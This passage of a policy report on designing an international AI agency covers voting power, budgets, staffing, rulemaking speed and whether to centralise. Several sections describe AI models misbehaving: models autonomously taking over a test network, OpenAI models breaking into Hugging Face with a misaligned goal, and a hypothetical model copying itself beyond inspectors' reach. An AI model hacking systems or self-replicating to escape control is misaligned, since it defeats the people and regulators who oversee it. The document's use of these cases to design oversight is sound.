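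Other countries joined Intelsat because they wanted to use its satellites, and the United States gradually gave up control because it wanted customers and partners. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network, Intersputnik. An American AI agency could follow a similar course and also face a rival.

### Counting who has power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose an agency has four voters with these invented weights: the United States 60, China 20, the EU 10 and all other members together 10. A decision needs either 67 or 75 of the 100 votes.

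The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's voting power by how often its vote is decisive. A member is decisive in a coalition if the coalition has enough votes to win but would lose without that member. The member's power is the number of possible coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Four voters can form 15 coalitions. The seven without the United States have at most 40 votes, and the United States alone has 60, so all eight lose. The table shows which voters are decisive in the other seven. Its last column adds a double-majority rule, which also requires the support of three of the four voters.

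| Coalition | Votes | Decisive at 67 | Decisive at 75 | Decisive at 67 or 75 with three of four voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, China | 80 | US, China | US, China | Loses |
| US, EU | 70 | US, EU | Loses | Loses |
| US, others | 70 | US, others | Loses | Loses |
| US, China, EU | 90 | US | US, China | US, China, EU |
| US, China, others | 90 | US | US, China | US, China, others |
| US, EU, others | 80 | US | US, EU, others | US, EU, others |
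| All four | 100 | US | US | US |

At a quota of 67, the United States casts seven of the ten decisive votes and each of the other three members casts one, so the United States has 70 percent of the power and the others have 10 percent each. China has twice the EU's votes but no more power, because the United States needs only one partner to reach the quota, and any one of the other three is enough.

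With the threshold at 75, the United States is decisive five times, China three times, and the EU and the other members once each. Their shares become 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent. China gains even though the voting weights are unchanged, because the United States and the EU can no longer form a majority on their own.

The United States can block any decision at both quotas, since the other members have only 40 votes combined. At a quota of 60 or less, it could pass anything alone, and the other members would have no power. China gets a veto only if the quota exceeds 80. At 81, the United States and China would each have 37.5 percent of the power, and the EU and the others 12.5 percent each. An agency meant to bind both countries would need a quota above 80 or an explicit veto for each.

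The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but some governments are more likely to vote together than others. If the United States and the EU always voted together, they would have 70 votes. They would then win every vote under a quota of 67, but would need support from China or another member under a quota of 75. A Chinese negotiator should therefore care more about the quota than about a few extra votes for China.

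### What a double majority changes

With the double majority, the United States is decisive four times and each other member twice, so their shares of power are 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent at either quota. The United States now needs two partners instead of one. China has more power than at a plain quota of 67. It has less than at a plain quota of 75, because it can no longer form a majority with the United States alone. The United States keeps its veto, as it would at any quota above 40.

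The example treats all the other members as one voter. In a real agency they might be a hundred governments, and a rule that required a majority of states would let them block everything if they voted together. To tighten limits on a chemical already under control, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer requires a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI agency could similarly require a majority among the states that host frontier developers and another among those that don't. Either group could then block a rule, so neither could impose one on the other.

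The default outcome when a vote fails matters as much as the quota. If an inspection needs 67 votes to begin, the United States, with 60, can block any inspection of its own data centers. If the inspection goes ahead unless 67 votes stop it, as under the OPCW's rule for challenge inspections, the United States needs a partner to block it. The coalitions are the same, so the United States still has 70 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index, but it has lost its veto over inspections. In 1946, Baruch tried to abolish the veto over punishments outright. A great power would give up much less under a rule that reverses the vote only for inspections, so such a rule has a better chance of being accepted.

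Founders could use a reversed vote for inspections, a double majority for changes to technical limits, and consensus for anything that widens the agency's mandate. This is more complicated than a single rule, but a government may accept being outvoted on one inspection if it knows that nobody can widen the mandate without its consent.

### Seats for companies and experts

Frontier developers know more about their models than any government does, and they will have to carry out whatever the agency decides. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, gives private groups votes. Each country sends two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and all four vote independently. This works partly because employers and workers have opposing interests. AI developers have no such opponent, and if the agency gave each of the five largest a vote, they would often vote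 the same way on compliance costs.

The International Telecommunication Union admits companies as members of its technical sectors, where they help write standards, but only governments vote on its treaties. An AI agency should follow this model. Companies could propose tests, comment on drafts and correct factual errors in reports about them, but they should not vote on standards or violations. Smaller and open-source developers should be admitted alongside the largest ones.

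The Global Green Growth Institute reserves places on its council for experts and other people from outside government. On an AI council, such members could explain test results to diplomats who have never run a test. But many people with the necessary skills have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. The agency could give experts a single fixed term, require them to publish their financial interests, and let them decide technical questions, such as whether a model passed a test. Governments should decide how to respond to violations, because they would have to apply the penalties.

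### How deadlock and capture show themselves

Deadlock can be hard to notice because an organization that can't agree may still hold meetings and publish reports. A clearer sign is that members take decisions to another body. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a large majority adopted it. The conference has not produced a treaty since. Vacant posts are another sign. The World Trade Organization's appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now avoid the result by appealing, since the court can't hear the appeal.

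The simplest test for an AI agency is how long its technical limits go unrevised while models improve. The founding agreement could keep the agency working during a dispute by automatically extending last year's budget, keeping officials in place until members choose successors, and letting a technical committee update the limits unless the council votes to block the change.

Capture is harder to see because the agency keeps making decisions. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021 an outside law firm found that staff had changed the data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes raised China from 85th place to 78th. The Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital when the changes were made. It abandoned the ranking in 2021.

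An agency that certified AI regulators or reported on data centers would face the same pressure from its largest members. Possible signs of that pressure include late changes to findings, different verdicts on similar evidence, and thresholds set just above one developer's newest model. Outsiders could notice these only if the agency published its drafts, or at least a record of who changed a finding and why. If those documents had to stay secret, an auditor who reports to the whole membership could compare the inspectors' original findings with the version that reached the council.

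## Money, staff and the speed of rulemaking

A government that loses a vote can still weaken an agency by paying its dues late. An AI agency would also compete for staff with the companies it oversees, and it would need to change its rules before the models they cover became obsolete.

### What existing bodies cost

The table gives regular budgets for 2026, taken from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), a budget decision by the OPCW (2025), the CTBTO's annual report and ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025).

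| Body | Budget for 2026 | Main source | Other money and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442 million | Dues | Gifts, needed for another €188 million of planned work |
| OPCW | €83 million | Dues (€80 million) | Gifts for most of the work in Syria, and repayment of some inspection costs |
| CTBTO | $81 million plus €59 million | Dues | Gifts, and experts whom governments lend |
| ICAO | 120 million Canadian dollars | Dues (about 88 percent) | Sales, project fees, lent staff and free offices |
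| FATF | Far smaller, for a secretariat housed at the OECD | Dues | Evaluators whom governments lend |

These are small sums for the AI industry. At 2025 prices, the 40,000 chips in the data center from the earlier inspection example would cost about $1.25 billion, more than twice the IAEA's regular budget.

Many governments still insist on zero nominal growth, which means that budgets stay the same while prices rise. For 2026 and 2027 this left the IAEA with €51 million less than it would have had if its budget had kept pace with prices. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, as ICAO assumes, a budget frozen for ten years ends up buying about a quarter less. The OPCW's members approved 210 routine inspections of chemical plants for 2026, and India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) calls for a return to the 241 that were normal before the pandemic. An AI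 agency has to build harder tests every year, so its founders should write an automatic budget increase into the agreement.

### Dues, gifts, fees and levies

Assessed contributions are the steadiest source of funding, and members can't choose what the money pays for. The UN bases each member's share on national income, with discounts for poorer countries, a ceiling of 22 percent and a floor of 0.001 percent.

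Donors of voluntary funds usually choose how the money is spent. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained in 2008 that voluntary support "invariably has conditions attached", according to Dawn's *Lack of funds threatens IAEA, says ElBaradei*. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann explain that some governments froze the IAEA's budget and then paid separately for the programs they cared about. An AI agency that relied on gifts might get plenty of money to test Chinese open-weight models and none to visit American data centers, or the reverse.

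Voluntary contributions can come with fewer conditions. ICAO has a new fund for unearmarked donations, with a suggested amount for each state based on its dues. The fund's target is 10.5 million Canadian dollars over three years, less than 3 percent of the regular budget. The IAEA gives states a reason to pay into its voluntary fund for technical cooperation. When it allocates projects, it considers how much of its target each country has paid, according to VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023). An AI agency could likewise consider payments when allocating training and computing time, but not when deciding on inspections.

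Fees are a suitable source of income for an agency that issues licenses. The European Medicines Agency gets about 90 percent of its income from fees paid by drug companies. But an AI agency funded this way would lose income whenever developers released fewer models, and it would have a reason to keep its applicants happy.

Under a levy, companies pay whether or not they apply for anything. For example, governments tell the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, and the funds bill those companies. Governments could similarly report which companies own large amounts of AI compute. Industry money would raise the same suspicion as in self-regulation, though companies have less influence over a body they must pay by law. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) charges both states and its company members.

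### Dues by compute

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) divides most of its budget among member states according to the tonnage of the ships registered in each. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for owners worldwide, therefore pay more than most large economies, but they can recover the money from shipowners through registration fees. For AI, the equivalent of tonnage would be compute.

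This example assumes that an AI agency needs €439 million a year, the amount that the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) divides among members for 2026. The IAEA starts from the UN scale but raises the largest payer's share from 22 to 25 percent and multiplies most other shares by about 0.96. For compute, the example uses a 2025 Epoch AI survey, which found that about 75 percent of the capacity of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The example also assumes that Dominica, a Caribbean state that pays the minimum, has no large cluster.

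| Payer | UN scale | IAEA's basic scale | Compute | Half UN scale, half compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €96.6 million | €109.7 million | €329.2 million | €212.9 million |
| China | €87.8 million | €84.5 million | €65.8 million | €76.8 million |
| Dominica | €4,390 | €4,390 | €0 | €2,195 |
| All others | €254.6 million | €244.8 million | €43.9 million | €149.2 million |

If dues were based on each country's share of AI compute, the United States would pay more than three times as much and China would pay a quarter less. China's true share may be higher, because the survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese owners disclose less.

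This formula is attractive because the countries that cause most of the work would pay for it. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, dues would be only about €22 a year per chip, less than 0.1 percent of the chip's price. Hiding 1 percent of the world's compute from the agency would save a government only €4.4 million a year, so dues would give it little extra reason to hide chips.

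A bigger drawback is that the United States would provide three quarters of the budget and would probably ask for a matching share of the votes. Capping its contribution at 25 percent of the budget would prevent this, but other members would then have to pay most of the difference. The mixed formula with a cap, plus a levy on companies to fill the gap, seems most workable.

### When a large contributor pays late

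The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) reports that the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned at the start of July 2026, "We don’t have cash beyond August." The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years, and China had yet to pay about $430 million of its $635 million for 2026. Only 119 of the 193 members had paid their dues, but the others could not have closed the gap without the United States and China. IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the year's budget, already deeply cut, largely followed a proposal to remove almost 19 percent of posts.

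A UN rule made matters worse by requiring the organization to return unspent money to its members, even when the money was unspent because they had never paid it. The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). An AI agency should never adopt a rule like this.

Inspection bodies also run short of money. In June 2026 the IAEA could pay for its operations only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The United States and China together owe about 45 percent of its budget. The only penalty is the loss of voting rights once a member is more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can withhold money for a long time and still vote. Deutsch reports that the OPCW's new director general told staff in November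 that operations would pause in December. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 percent a year earlier.

If an agency spends evenly over the year and a member that owes 25 percent of the dues doesn't pay, the agency loses three months of work. Under the compute formula, the United States could stop the agency's work for nine months by withholding its dues. The OPCW aims to keep a reserve of €8 million to €9 million, which would last about five weeks. An AI agency should hold a reserve at least as large as the largest member's annual dues, and it should raise that money before it opens, while its founders are still enthusiastic. A levy that companies pay directly to the agency would also help, because a government could then stop the money only by changing its law.

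### Hiring people who can test frontier models

ICAO spends 83 percent of its regular budget on staff and follows the UN's common pay system. Under that system, a specialist at grade P-4, which usually requires seven years' experience, started at about $85,000 a year in 2025. A cost-of-living supplement raised this to roughly $120,000 in Vienna, tax-free. At the time, Anthropic advertised research jobs at about $300,000 to $600,000, excluding stock, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

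A public body can still do demanding work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had not deliberately built a way into the network, and an earlier OpenAI model had never taken it over. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability. The test had no active defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

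In 2025 the institute had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, so this one national institute costs nearly as much as the whole OPCW. It paid staff up to £145,000, about half of which was a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. That is far below what companies pay, yet its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers evidently accept a large pay cut for public work that gives them early access to frontier models.

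An international agency could copy the allowance if its founders kept it outside the UN pay system. A hundred specialists at €500,000 each would cost €50 million a year, or 11 percent of a budget the size of the IAEA's. Politics is a bigger obstacle than money, because governments that refuse to raise budgets in line with inflation are unlikely to approve salaries higher than their ministers'. International bodies also try to recruit from every region, but experts on frontier AI are concentrated in a few countries.

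Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee and usually keeps paying the salary, saves money but divides loyalties. Governments lent most of the UN inspectors who searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the mission to intercept Iraqi military communications. The commission that replaced it hired its inspectors as UN employees. An AI agency could borrow people from companies to design tests, but should not let them examine their employer or its rivals.

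Fixed terms help keep an agency's expertise current. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years, though this also means losing experienced inspectors. Terms of three to five years would suit an AI agency better, but inspectors near the end of a term may be lenient with a company that could hire them next. The agency could bar inspectors from joining any developer they had inspected for the first six months after they leave, and pay them during that time.

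The agency could also have national institutes test models on its behalf. The OPCW has at least two approved national laboratories analyze each sample, so no single government controls the result. Similarly, British and Japanese institutes could separately test the same American model. An institute should not have the deciding say on a developer from its own country, since its government may want the model to pass. One drawback of using foreign institutes is that they learn what the model can do before the public does.

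Automated evaluation would reduce the need for staff. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the British network cost only $168. But designing the network took skilled people, and it can't be used to rank later models that, like Astra, succeed every time. No model beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026. An agency would therefore need a steady supply of new tests. If it used AI to write or grade them, it should use models from several competitors of the developer under review.

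### How long a rule takes

Ho and colleagues expected that the pace of AI would make it difficult for an international body to keep its standards up to date. The table shows how long five changes took elsewhere. The last column gives the number of models a developer would release in that time at a rate of one per quarter.

| Change | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Months | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
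| Chemical weapons schedules: Novichok agents added | October 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | 20 | 7 |
| IMO: security rules for ships and ports | November 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | 31 | 10 |
| ICAO: airlines must track aircraft over oceans | February 2015 | November 2015 | November 2018 | 45 | 15 |
| FATF: more information must travel with payments | February 2024 | June 2025 | End of 2030 | 82 | 27 |
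| ICAO: four more council seats | By October 2016 | October 2016 | June 2026 | 116 | 39 |

Each of the first three changes followed a shock. The schedules changed after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018, the shipping rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the tracking standard after a Malaysian airliner vanished in 2014. Even the quickest change would be too slow for AI, because if training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a compute limit would be about twenty times too high by the time it took effect.

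Enlarging ICAO's council was slowest because it required a treaty amendment, which states had to ratify one by one. The amendment took effect on 12 June 2026, according to ATCNews' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026).

Much of the delay in the other cases came after adoption. ICAO needed nine months to agree on aircraft tracking and then gave airlines three years to prepare. A rule requiring AI developers to run another test would need far less notice because they would not have to refit aircraft. The FATF's experience with cryptocurrency suggests that countries can be slow to comply even when rules are adopted quickly. The FATF extended its recommendations to cryptocurrency in October 2018 and added detailed requirements eight months later. In 2024 it found that about three quarters of the countries it had assessed still complied only partly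 or not at all.

### A slow treaty with fast annexes

Under tacit acceptance, a new rule binds every member on a set date unless enough of them object beforehand. The IMO's main safety convention, SOLAS, has used this procedure since its 1974 version. An amendment fails only if objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half the world's merchant tonnage. The 1960 version required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted under that rule between 1966 and 1973 took effect.

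Copying the tonnage test would be a mistake for an AI agency. If states with half the world's compute could block a rule, the United States could block one alone.

An AI treaty could put its provisions in three layers:

1. The treaty itself sets out the agency's purpose, its rights of entry and the limits of its power. Changes need ratification.
2. An annex contains compute thresholds and dangerous capability levels. The council adopts a change, members have 60 days to object, and the change takes effect 30 days later.
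3. A manual describes the tests. The agency's staff can revise it at any time after consulting outside experts, but they can't use it to create new duties.

A change to the annex would take at least 90 days, about the time between a developer's releases. In an emergency, the council could immediately impose a temporary rule, which would lapse unless members confirmed it. International drug control has a precedent for acting this quickly. Under the 1961 narcotics convention, a UN commission's decision to control a new drug binds each country on the day that country receives the notice.

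The main objection is that states would bind themselves to rules they have not seen. A parliament might ratify a treaty that covers training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and find a few years later that it also covers university laboratories. Silence is also weak evidence of consent, since a small government may have nobody who can assess a technical proposal within 60 days. Changes would be easier to follow if they were made on two fixed dates a year and each came with a plain explanation.

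The treaty could also limit how far the council may change the annex. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* mentions a similar arrangement for American medical devices that change after they go on sale. Once the regulator approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application. States could likewise let the council lower the threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to no less than 10²⁴. At a sixfold improvement each year, the council would reach that floor in about two and a half years. Parliaments would then have to decide again, which some will consider a safeguard and others a way to paralyze the agency.

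Opt-outs are riskier. SOLAS does not bind a state to an amendment it has rejected, and ICAO's members can file differences from its standards. Either rule would let a country with frontier developers escape the provisions written mainly for it. A better concession would be to let an objecting state delay a change once, for six months, while the council reconsiders it.

None of this speeds up the passage of the national laws that apply the annex to developers. Members would therefore need to let their regulators adopt annex changes without a new act of parliament, and the agency could make this a condition of joining.

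## One agency or several bodies

The IAEA, the usual model for a single AI agency, shares its field with other bodies. A UN scientific committee assesses the effects of radiation, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agrees on export rules, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators reviews power plants. Political scientists call this a regime complex, in which overlapping institutions govern one subject and none is in charge of the others. The founders of an AI agency would have to decide which jobs to give it and which to leave to other bodies.

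### Arguments for and against one body

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other fields, mainly trade and the environment. One organization, the World Trade Organization (WTO), dominates trade governance, while hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings and staff.

A central body has more political power than several separate ones. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking WTO rules. Environmental governance has no central body, and the policies of its separate bodies have clashed. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to resolve the contradiction. AI bodies could also clash if one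 encouraged developers to publish model weights for the benefit of poorer countries and another tried to keep those weights secret.

One body should also be more efficient, because separate bodies each need scarce machine learning experts and a small foreign ministry can't send someone to every meeting. But a common parent organization doesn't guarantee efficiency. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes UN agencies fighting one another over AI mandates as donations shrink.

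When several bodies cover a subject, governments can take an issue to whichever suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one. Cihon and colleagues therefore leave open whether forum shopping helps or hurts. In AI, forum shopping probably favors the United States and China, since any forum on frontier models would lose most of its purpose if they stayed away.

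The first argument against a central body is that it would be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 percent cut. The World AI Cooperation Organization was much quicker, but its members did not have to accept inspectors.

A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists can focus their efforts on it, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. A regime complex fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, but those parts often depend on the same governments. Late American payments have left the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW short of money in the same year. Large companies can also afford to lobby in every forum, unlike small countries and charities. Cihon and colleagues suggest making a central body less brittle with expiry dates, regular renegotiation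 and a modular structure that can grow.

The hardest problem is that an agreement can have many members or strict rules, but seldom both. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. Using several bodies with different members can avoid some of this trade-off. For example, every country could help assess the science, while only the countries that host large data centers would accept inspections.

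Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be better or worse than fragmentation, depending on how well it is designed. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to.

### The polycentric alternative

Supporters of polycentric governance want many centers of authority that try different rules and learn from one another. The political economist Elinor Ostrom applied this idea to climate policy. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *International Affairs* in 2024 that strengthening existing AI institutions was more realistic than creating a central one, because rivalry between states would obstruct a new body too. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper likewise expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge.

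Learning from experiments requires someone to measure the results. *AI explained*, from the UN's information center for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports that there are more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, but that hardly anyone tests whether they work. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, reply that critics undervalue rules already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. They fear that dismissing those rules encourages governments to act at their own discretion, as the United States did against Anthropic in June.

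Both points have merit, but countries can safely experiment with different rules only when a failure stays local. Weak rules for medical chatbots mostly harm a country's own patients, while weak rules for securing the weights of frontier AI models put everyone at risk if the weights are stolen.

The table shows what the main existing bodies could contribute.

| Body | Job it could do | Main limitation |
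|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence | Can't demand data from companies |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Let all governments compare policies | Meets for up to two days a year and can't make rules |
| OECD | Collect reports of incidents | Can't compel companies to report |
| ISO and IEC, which write industrial standards | Write technical standards | Don't check compliance themselves |
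| Network of national AI institutes | Test models | Mostly depends on developers for access |
| European Commission | Restrict or recall a model | Covers only the EU market |

None of the bodies in the regime complex can inspect data centers worldwide, so the complex has not filled its most important gap, judged by the third of the 2020 tests.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC has assessed published climate research since 1988. Governments and observer organizations nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, which the governments elect, chooses the authors. For the current round of reports, it chose 664 of the 3,771 nominees.

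The authors write a draft for other experts to criticize, then a second draft that governments also comment on. Governments accept the long report as a whole. They approve its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, while the authors make sure the wording still matches the science.

A government that has approved every line of a report can't easily dispute the findings later, but line-by-line approval also gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In 2014 governments cut about three quarters of the section on international cooperation from an IPCC summary, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the underlying chapter. The chapter kept the findings, but far fewer people read the chapters. Oweke says that a full cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI assessment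 that took six years would describe models no longer in use.

### The UN's scientific panel

Governments choose the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but do not approve what they write. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's size at 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. At most two may share a nationality or employer, and none may work for the UN. They must disclose conflicts of interest and may not address military AI.

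More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries responded to an open call for candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, but the panel has two members from the United States and two from China.

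The panel's members publish what they broadly agree on, and no member has to endorse every point. Governments have a cruder form of control, because the General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel's terms of reference continue.

By early December 2026 the panel had published at least three documents. In its preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that it may be too late to act by the time governments have enough evidence to regulate AI. It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

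The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and dealt with the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to between May and July, so the brief came at least seven weeks after it ended. That is much faster than the IPCC, but too slow to help in an emergency.

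In November, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarized a second brief, which found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models and that people can get around safeguards more easily in some languages for which developers have little data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

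The panel is formally independent of governments, but outsiders can't easily check how independent it is in practice. Tucker and colleagues point out that the July report lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, or members' individual interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In the report, the panel also warned about developers assessing their own models, yet it relied heavily on developers' results. Tucker and colleagues do not allege that anyone has captured the panel, but they want it to publish members' interests, explain how it reaches conclusions and show where members disagree.

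The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise between the IPCC's method and the panel's. An advisory council could add dissenting footnotes, change the annual report's wording by a two-thirds vote and approve the final text. No single member could block a finding, but a two-thirds majority could remove one. Allowing the council only to add footnotes would be safer, since readers would see both the finding and the objection.

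The *International AI Safety Report* is separate from the UN panel's report and has advisers nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and co-chairs the UN panel. Having two reports duplicates some work but gives governments a second opinion, and they would still have one report if the General Assembly ended the panel.

### Why assessment might stay separate

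If a scientific finding automatically led to inspections or trade restrictions, governments would fight over its wording. Companies would also have a stronger reason to withhold data from the scientists. An agency that licensed a model and later investigated harm it caused would be assessing its own decision. In climate governance, the IPCC assesses the evidence, and governments negotiate commitments separately under a UN treaty.

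A scientific panel separate from the inspection agency may know less about an accident than an inspector would. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesize existing research, and it has no right to see a developer's logs. An agency could give the panel anonymized inspection data and let it publish conclusions without the agency's approval. The inspectors would still need their own scientists, because they can't wait for an annual report to interpret a test.

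### National institutes as a testing arm

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Its ten founding members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

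The new name describes the work better than the old one. In one joint exercise, members tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Japanese. In another, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These exercises show when two institutes get different results because they set up the same test differently. An agency would need to settle those differences before it used a score against anyone.

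The network could become the testing arm of a larger system fairly quickly, because its members already have staff and computers. But it has no treaty, and most of its members test frontier models only when a developer agrees. Their abilities also vary widely, and few other members could repeat the British institute's hardest tests. The network would therefore need shared equipment. It would also need a way to exchange results with Chinese testers, even if China never joined.

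### A dangerous model in a split system

Suppose four bodies divide the work: the UN panel handles science, the network tests models, a standards organization defines danger levels, and an inspectorate with 40 member states visits data centers. An American developer sells access to a new model worldwide. The Japanese and Singaporean institutes find that it can break into well-defended computers and copy itself onto them.

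1. **Day 1:** The institutes confirm the result. Their contracts with the developer forbid them to share the method, so they send the other bodies a one-page summary.
2. **Day 8:** The standards organization reads the summary. Its danger level covers models that break in without human help, but the testers gave this model a password to start with. The staff can't tell whether the password mattered and ask for the logs.
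3. **Day 18:** The developer has released the logs, and the standards organization decides that the model crosses the danger level. It can't order a suspension, so it notifies the inspectorate.
4. **Day 22:** Inspectors find the model at the developer's main data center. They learn of another copy in a country that belongs to the testing network but not to the inspectorate. They can't enter that site, and their secrecy rules prevent them from telling the testers where it is.
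5. **Day 27:** The US government receives the inspectors' report and orders the developer to suspend the main service. The foreign copy keeps running.

The UN panel published a careful brief two months later. Nobody in this example broke a rule or did bad work. The standards organization spent the first ten days after it received the summary recovering information that the testers already had, and the foreign copy escaped because the testing and inspection bodies had different members.

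The four bodies could prevent much of this by agreeing on emergency procedures beforehand. Access contracts should let testers share full results when they find a serious danger. One body should take charge from the first report and keep a shared file. If two institutes independently get the same result, regulators in member countries could suspend the model for a few days while the standards organization decides.

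### The same incident in a deadlocked agency

Now suppose one agency does all four jobs. Its testers confirm the danger on day 1, and its standards staff read the full logs on day 2. By day 3 its inspectors have found both copies, because the second country is also a member. The director general asks the council to recommend a suspension.

The council works by consensus. The United States argues that a new filter would be enough, but China won't accept a filter without a suspension. The agency's staff can't publish their findings until the council votes. When the agency opened, most governments closed their own testing teams to save money, so their regulators have no independent evidence to act on. They suspend the model only on day 90, after someone leaks the test results.

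In the split system, any national regulator that trusted the Japanese and Singaporean testers could have acted on the summary. The single agency has better information but withholds it from those who could use it.

In a rough comparison using these invented dates, a working agency gets the main service suspended on day 3, a deadlocked one on day 90 and the split system on day 27. The single agency is then faster on average if it deadlocks in fewer than about 28 percent of incidents (24/87). If emergency procedures cut the split system's time to seven days, that threshold would fall to about 5 percent. The average also understates the danger of a 90-day delay, since a model that copies itself may be impossible to remove by then.

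A single agency could guard against deadlock by letting its director general warn all members without a council vote. Governments should also keep some of their own testers, even though this costs more, so that a regulator can check the warning and act on it.

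## Support for an agency and how to found one

Many companies and governments say they want international oversight of frontier AI. Most of them mean a forum to agree on tests and share information, and very few have asked for inspectors with a right to enter data centers. An agency's founders will overestimate how much they can put in a treaty if they count supporters of a forum as supporters of an inspectorate.

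### What the companies want

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or compute be subject to an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily following rules the agency might one day set.

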